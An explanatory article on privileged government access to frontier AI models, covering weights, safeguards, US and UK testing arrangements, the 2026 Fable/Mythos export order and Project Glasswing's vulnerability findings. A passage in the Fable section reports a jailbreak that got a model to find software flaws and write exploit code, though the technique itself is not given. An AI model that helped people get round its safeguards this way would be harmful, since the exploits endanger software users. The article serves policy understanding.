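# Early government access to frontier AI models and the risks of secrecy

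## What is privileged state access to an AI model?

Privileged state access is a government's ability to examine or use an AI model earlier or more deeply than others outside the company that built it. The United States and the United Kingdom both have it. It ranges from advance notice of a launch to a government laboratory running its own copy of the model on a classified network. Officials want access mainly for security, since they would rather understand a model that helps people break into computers before criminals can use it. Critics worry about who checks the officials, what independent researchers no longer get to see, and the power of a state that has a tool others lack. Since August 2026, critics in the United States have also complained that part of the rulebook is secret.

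### Models, weights and the months before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A developer trains one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and keep it. Ordinary users have no access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and the developer can monitor the traffic or cut a user off.

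Developers also add safeguards. Some are built into the weights through extra training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Safeguards complicate testing because a tester who gets a refusal cannot easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are hiding it.

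Months can pass between finishing a model and releasing it. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition and that the public would not get for months. Testing explains some of the delay. Competition explains some too, since a model that speeds up a company's own research may be worth more in-house than on sale. Developers put such models to work on code, training data and safety research, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

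Early state access happens in this gap. Delaney and Acharya call the gap a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to repair software before attackers get anything comparable. A thief also gains most from stealing a model during this gap, and every additional person with access, including people in government, adds another way for it to leak. Delaney and Acharya note that in July 2025 a staffer at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, another developer.

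### Degrees of access

The most limited form of access is advance notice, in which a developer tells officials that a model is coming and roughly what it can do. Officials cannot check the description, but they can arrange for testers and warn the operators of important networks.

A developer may also share its own test results. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes roughly this approach. It requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and officials do not need access to a model. How much officials learn depends on how detailed the results are. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from yes-or-no assurances about the developer's tests to full reports and transcripts. Full reports let a reader catch a badly designed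 test, but they cover only what the developer thought to test.

Querying the model removes that limit. Officials can ask it their own questions and may draw on knowledge that the company lacks, some of it classified. With this "black-box" access, testers see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. No set of prompts covers everything a model might do, so testers may find no problems only because they chose poor prompts or ran out of time. Testing periods are often short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems.

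Querying a version without safeguards gives a better estimate of the worst that a thief, or a user who defeats the safeguards, could do with the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, often receives models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and its agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

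When an evaluator has a version of a model without safeguards, examining the model and using it become hard to tell apart. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a version in a cyberattack. They have a rogue tester in mind, but an intelligence agency acting on orders would have the same opportunity.

With "white-box" access, testers can read a model's internal states and retrain it for experiments. They can do this through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. These methods can expose dangerous behaviour that questioning the model misses. A government that only wants to understand a model therefore has little need for its own copy.

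Governments hold a model's weights mostly in order to use the model. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network, for work that would include studies of how plutonium ages. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving under armed guard with the weights in locked metal briefcases, in a passage that van der Weij reproduced on the forum LessWrong. A copy on a closed network can work on secret data, and the developer cannot monitor its use as it would a customer's. The main limits on that use are then the contract and the government's own rules.

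Company engineers can also work inside an agency. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic espionage and code-breaking, to help it use Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) summarises the report and notes that it left unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set the model up. In either case, the agency gets skill in prompting the model, adapting it and connecting it to other tools, which does not come with the weights.

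A say over release gives a government power over the developer as well as knowledge of the model. Britain's government ruled this out when it set up its testing institute in 2023, saying the institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions" (quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm). *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how a Chinese registration scheme, by contrast, became a licence in practice once regulators began to withhold approval until a model's politics satisfied them.

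Whether the United States licenses AI models is disputed. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting system de facto licensing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming the models or its sources. The NSA has since said that it is not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

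A government does not have to go through these degrees in order. Los Alamos obtained the weights of a model that the public could already use, but this gave it no say over the next model. A regulator could block a release after reading only the developer's own report.

### Early, exclusive and secret

Access can also be early, exclusive or governed by secret rules. These properties are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other two. If a regulator tests a new medicine under published rules before it goes on sale, and every pharmacy then stocks it, the regulator's access is only early. If the manufacturer sells the medicine only to the army, under a public contract, and the army doesn't see it before the day it buys it, the army's access is only exclusive. If every pharmacy already stocks the medicine when the regulator starts checking it against criteria it refuses to publish,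 only the rules are secret.

There are AI examples of each. In August 2024 NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements giving the US government access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. This was early access to models that the public was going to get anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a preview of Mythos to around 40 organisations. It disclosed the restriction but named only 12 of the organisations. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites a source who said the NSA was among the rest. The NSA's access was exclusive in that most of the world had none, though private firms had it too.

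The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but kept the rules secret, although the executive order behind the framework is public. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported no change in September.

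Early access shuts others out while it lasts. If general release follows within weeks, outsiders can test the same model and find what officials missed, but they cannot if the model is never released or the state keeps a stronger version than the public gets. Secret rules make it hard for outsiders to know which is happening.

### Software flaws and encryption

Much of the argument about early access concerns software flaws such as zero-day vulnerabilities, which are unknown to the people who could fix them. Someone who finds one can report it so that the software's maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into systems. A capable model can help both attackers and defenders find these flaws faster. If defenders get the model first, they have a head start, but it helps only if they find and fix flaws before it ends.

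The other kind of weakness is mathematical. Public-key encryption lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret. One common method works because multiplying two numbers is easier than recovering them from their product. For example, it is easier to multiply 53 by 61 than to find the two factors of 3,233. With large enough numbers, finding the factors is estimated to take an ordinary computer billions of years. The recipient publishes the product, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret the factors needed to unscramble it. According to Open Quantum Safe's *Post-quantum cryptography*, public-key methods protect every "https" web page on which people type passwords or card numbers.

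This protection lasts only as long as nobody has a fast way to solve the underlying problem. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to calculate in a different way, would provide one. Post-quantum encryption therefore uses other problems, which experts believe will be too hard for both quantum and conventional computers. NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* describes how the agency chose its new methods by publishing 69 candidates and inviting the world's cryptographers to break them. The cryptographers found weaknesses in some, and Andrew Regenscheid, a NIST mathematician, says in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* that such results build confidence in the remaining candidates. NIST issued the first three standards in 2024.

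A new mathematical method could also break encryption, perhaps without a quantum computer. VandeHei reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now protecting the internet, but that these weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards.

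Weaknesses like these take much longer to fix than ordinary software flaws. According to NIST, moving the world's systems to a new encryption method can take 10 to 20 years. The move also doesn't protect messages that spies have already copied and stored in the hope of reading them later, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later".

### How government testing began, and what changed in 2026

Government testing of frontier models started as a check on companies. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, ten countries, the European Union and leading developers backed testing models before and after release for risks to national security, safety and society. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK chair's statement from the summit, also records a plan to share results, when safe, with other countries where a model would be used. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said companies should not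 "mark their own homework", and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

Days earlier, President Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which required frontier developers to share safety test results with the US government. President Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office in January 2025, as Loesel recounts. His administration kept the voluntary agreements of 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI but renegotiated them, renamed the US institute CAISI, and in May 2026 added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The stated subject of the agreements changed from "AI safety research, testing and evaluation" in the 2024 announcement to "national security testing" in the 2026 one.

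Cyber capability explains much of that shift. Unlike a health and safety inspector who finds a hazard, an intelligence agency that finds a model able to break into foreign networks may want to use it, and defenders could use the same ability to secure networks at home. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI* relayed a description of Mythos as able to find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Loesel thinks Mythos prompted the White House to consider reviewing models before release. By late August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA both protects US government systems and spies on foreign ones, so it has reason to want a new model for both purposes.

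### Two earlier attempts to control dangerous knowledge

People debating these arrangements often cite nuclear history. After the Second World War, the United States put nuclear weapons information into a legal category, Restricted Data, that makes it secret from the moment it exists. The comparison is attractive because in both cases a few laboratories hold something powerful and their government fears that a rival will steal it. Delaney and Acharya cite a RAND security scale for AI developers, in which the top level includes measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

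The other history concerns the NSA, which sought to read academic cryptography papers before publication when university researchers began to publish serious work on codes. In this case, the researchers worked outside government, and their results could protect the public as well as expose state secrets. The NSA now tests AI models, and cryptography research has become an issue again. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked AI companies to pause their code-breaking research, but according to Barrett, the NSA disputes that account.

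## How do governments get access before release today?

In the United States, early access now rests mainly on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 and the unpublished framework that implements it. Under the order, developers take part voluntarily. But ten days after the order, the administration used a different law to force a frontier model off the market, and lawyers, politicians and companies have argued since about whether a developer can really refuse.

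### Section 3 of the executive order

Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defending computer networks. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review scheme.

The scheme first requires agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model would not qualify for being unusually helpful to someone designing a pathogen. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

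The director of the NSA then makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. The wording could mean that the NSA director sets the threshold, judges each model against it, or both, but in each case an intelligence agency decides. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is consulted on the design of the scheme, but the director does not have to consult it before making the determination.

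Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot tell on its own whether a model exceeds it. The order therefore lets developers approach the government about models still under development. If a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the content of those requirements to the framework. The terms on "use" are important because they would determine whether an agency that receives a model for testing may also use it in its own operations.

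The 30-day period runs until developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", although news reports such as The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* commonly describe it as a preview before public release. Trusted partners are organisations that get the model before the public, and the order sets no limit on how long the public waits. If partners got a model two months before the public, officials could first see it three months before the public and still keep within their 30 days. An earlier draft, which the White House scrapped in May, would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web.

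Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The order contains no criteria for choosing among applicants, which makes favouritism possible.

The last clause of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security, a national security law website, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority anyway. However, the clause applies only to Section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

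### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by early June. Before Fable's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

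On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders had little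 to weigh against it because, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

An unnamed official gave the news site Axios a broader reason, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and it wanted the model locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government strengthened its own national security systems. This is an argument for giving the government a head start, and it differs from the jailbreak argument because Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but better safeguards on Fable would not reduce the work needed to secure government networks.

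Lutnick relied on export law. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

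It is doubtful that either provision covers what Fable's users were doing, since the weights never left Anthropic's servers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export law, so long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that the existing law did not cover it.

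The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this reply weak. Under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made related arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June.

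The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found, but that also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. For future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised government partners "expanded early access" to the models and their safeguards. Anthropic staff would work alongside the government's testers, and the company would set aside a significant amount of computing power for the testers' research. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and to show them its reports on hackers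 and other threats before publication.

In a shorter public account, Lutnick said that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models" (quoted in Here & Now's *Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are back on the market*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he also wrote of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic presented its commitments as partly a continuation of existing work, but after losing its newest product for almost three weeks, it ended the dispute by offering the government more early access than before.

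Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked him about a news story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the story, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences.

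### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, the day that Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, it released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said that the government had requested it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI cited no legal order. In a statement that Mayer Brown quoted, the company called the limited launch a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

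Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the partners. OpenAI said it had told the government about their participation, whereas Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials were unprepared and had not hired the experts they needed, which led to an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS). His criticism is harsh on CAISI, which was already evaluating frontier models. But evaluating a model is different from deciding whether to hold it back, and in June the government had no agreed threshold for that decision, as Transformer observed of the Fable order.

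### The August framework

The framework was supposed to provide a regular process. On 3 August the White House said it had met the order's 60-day deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then showed companies the final version at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that those companies were essentially relying on memory.

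The executive order classifies the benchmark but does not classify the framework or require it to be kept secret. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification did not mean the administration would "broadcast" the framework's contents to everyone.

Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from people who attended briefings. Attendees told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that a covered model is a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but that the framework does not clearly define either term. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The definition also seems broader than the one in the order, which is based only on cyber ability.

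During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who had used it. Officials from several offices would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public release. Officials learn more about the eventual product by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to change anything before launch.

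The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. It therefore leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo, since developers cannot recall copied weights the way Anthropic could switch off Fable in an evening. But many of the best open models are Chinese, and their makers were unlikely to join a scheme that relies on cooperation with Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for such models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, worried in the same article that the exemption could boost Chinese developers.

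Even the companies included in the discussions had basic questions. In September, sources told Axios that it was still unclear how a developer should begin the process and who would review its model. The framework also had no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release. Companies outside the discussions knew even less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described an industry worry that they might stay out of the scheme because they did not know enough about it. In October, Conner's open questions still included which models were covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

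### Is the American system voluntary?

The administration has a reasonable legal case that the review is voluntary. No federal statute requires developers to submit a model for it, and the order sets no penalty for declining. The clause that says the order creates no licence requirement covers only Section 3, so an export order under a separate law does not contradict it.

Officials can also defend the Fable order as an emergency measure. They had evidence of a way around the safeguards on a model with unusual hacking ability, and they lifted the restrictions within three weeks. Mayer Brown questions much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence services had a factual basis in the public record. Several critics accept that a government sometimes needs this kind of power. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concedes that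 the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

The critics' case rests on what happens to a developer who declines. Their best public evidence is an exchange at the July hearing, where Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order, S&P Global reported. The order keeps voluntary review separate from export controls, but Kessler, who is in charge of those controls, presented them as a consequence of avoiding review.

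The complaint comes from more than one political side. On the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really created an involuntary preapproval system. Two days earlier, the White House had publicly urged Meta to join the other large developers in submitting models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

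OpenAI's behaviour is weaker evidence than critics claim. The Center for American Progress is "certain" that the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic, and it very likely did, since Fable was still offline. But OpenAI might also have accepted a short delay to keep on good terms with a large customer, or because it shared some of the officials' concern. Its public statements don't show which motive mattered most.

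VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or withdrawn models. If he is right, those cases matter more than the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI told the public about in June, because outsiders cannot count refusals made before a model is announced or judge whether they were sensible. However, he gave no details of these cases, and "rejected" might mean anything from a ban to a request for more testing. He also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and he compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA denies that it is slowing AI, as Barrett reported. VandeHei did not write as a critic, and described the government's work with the companies on encryption as "smart, proactive thinking".

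Joining the review is voluntary, at least in law, but it is misleading to call the release of a model voluntary. Since June, leading American developers of closed models have had good reason to think they could lose a product if they launched it over officials' objections. That risk has much of the practical effect of a licensing requirement. Developers of open models and of less advanced closed models have not come under the same pressure, so "de facto licensing" describes the position of a few companies better than that of the whole industry.

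Those few companies also lack some protections that a licensing law would normally provide, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that major policy is increasingly made through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of one of several draft laws on the subject, told Nolan (2026) that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

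### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release with the developer's consent and has no say over the release. A company therefore risks little by showing the institute an unfinished model, but can also launch without fixing what the institute finds. British access to American models depends on the American government as well as on the companies. The order of 12 June covered foreign nationals everywhere, which, as written, included the British testers who had helped to examine Fable a few weeks earlier. According to Axios, it was still unclear in August whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the American framework.

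The European Union relies on a published statute, the AI Act. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to regulators. Axios noted that the American framework lacks this reporting duty. The European Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if the risk is serious enough, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Act does not give officials a set preview period, and developers of general-purpose models do not need the Commission's approval before launch. Officials may therefore not test a model until the public is already using it, but developers can read in advance what officials are allowed to do and can challenge their decisions in court.

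## How much security does a head start buy?

Supporters of early access want defenders to use a new model to repair software and prepare for attacks before criminals can use it. How much this helps depends on how quickly people fix flaws, how often attackers find the same flaws on their own, and how soon attackers get a comparable model.

### The case for early access

To use a software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as reading private files. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND report, studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and found that the median exploit took 22 days to develop. A model that writes exploits quickly removes much of that delay for anyone who has access to it.

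Finding and fixing flaws falls mostly to software makers, so supporters of state access have to explain why officials should be among the first users. One reason is that officials can bring classified knowledge to a test. An intelligence agency that has watched a foreign unit break into water companies can check whether a new model would make the unit's methods easier to use, while a developer that has never heard of those methods cannot test for them.

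Officials can also warn hospitals, banks and power companies, which are often slow to change their systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A warning is useful even before a fix exists, because operators can require a second proof of identity at login, tighten default settings and keep better logs. These steps make break-ins harder whichever flaw the attacker uses.

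Early contact may also protect the model. An agency that learns of a plan to steal the weights can warn the developer, and governments have long experience of guarding secrets from foreign spies. A thief would get the model without the classifiers that run on the developer's servers, and the head start would end that day. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted officials to act quickly for similar reasons, and its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat Mythos, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk.

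These arguments are reasonable, but little public evidence shows how often classified knowledge has improved a test or an official warning has stopped an attack. The best evidence about head starts comes from Project Glasswing, which a company ran with little government involvement.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners that would use Mythos Preview to secure their systems. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

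The group grew quickly. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the members into a larger programme that qualifying security professionals can apply to join.

Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, a company that runs and protects websites, found 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

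Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked some of the results before Anthropic reported them, and Anthropic sent others straight to the maintainers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws, including those found by other Claude models. It had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629.

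False alarms explain little of the gap. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed 94% of them. Checking flaws and designing fixes that don't break something else both take skilled people. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic said in May that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would leave out the slow ones. The dashboard suggests a much longer typical time. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat higher, since Anthropic may miss unannounced patches and some early reports were probably mistaken, but half of the flaws were probably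 still open.

Companies that own their code can patch flaws faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said they were faster largely because they were fixing their own software and did not have to wait for volunteers.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the whole account. He found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. The industry convention is to wait 90 days after discovery before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

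Anthropic has partly answered Schneier's complaint with a public ledger. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the ledger contains a cryptographic hash, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the details against it once Anthropic publishes them. Outsiders can also count the entries. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, under 1% of the flaws Anthropic said it had discovered. The rise to 629 by November may mean that repairs sped up in the autumn or that the two counts used different methods.

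### Did defenders need Mythos?

The Glasswing results show that defenders found many flaws with Mythos, but not that they needed Mythos to find them. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

On exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one score and plotted it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one the partners received. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute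 (AISI), also reported large gains in simulated attacks that require many steps.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of published flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had already checked their code with other AI scanners. Mythos then found one minor flaw and produced four false positives.

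Schneier wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. That overstates the evidence, because one heavily checked program is a poor guide to the rest. Epoch AI also found that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, and both would save time for the people who have the least of it. But he may be right that the number of flaws Mythos found is due more to effort than to a new ability.

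If older models can find most flaws, defenders can start repairing software with tools they already have and gain less from seeing the newest model early. Attackers would gain more from the newest model, because it would help them turn those flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's evidence is therefore a better argument for keeping a model like Mythos away from attackers for a while than for giving one agency early access.

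### A simple model of a 30-day head start

Suppose defenders use a new model to find 1,000 flaws and report all of them to the software's makers on the first day. Attackers get the same model 30 days later. Before then, they may find some of the flaws with their existing tools.

If others rediscover a share r of secret flaws in a year, and do so at a steady pace, the share they find in t days is:

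1 − (1 − r)^(t/365)

Here 1 − r is the share of flaws that stays secret for a year, and the exponent scales the year down to t days. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, the share that stays secret for 30 days is 0.943^(30/365), or about 0.995, so outsiders would find about 5 of the 1,000 flaws.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got a higher rate of rediscovery from a different kind of record. They looked at 2,679 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a security library, and counted those that more than one person had reported. In a famous case of rediscovery, a Google researcher and a Finnish company found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years.

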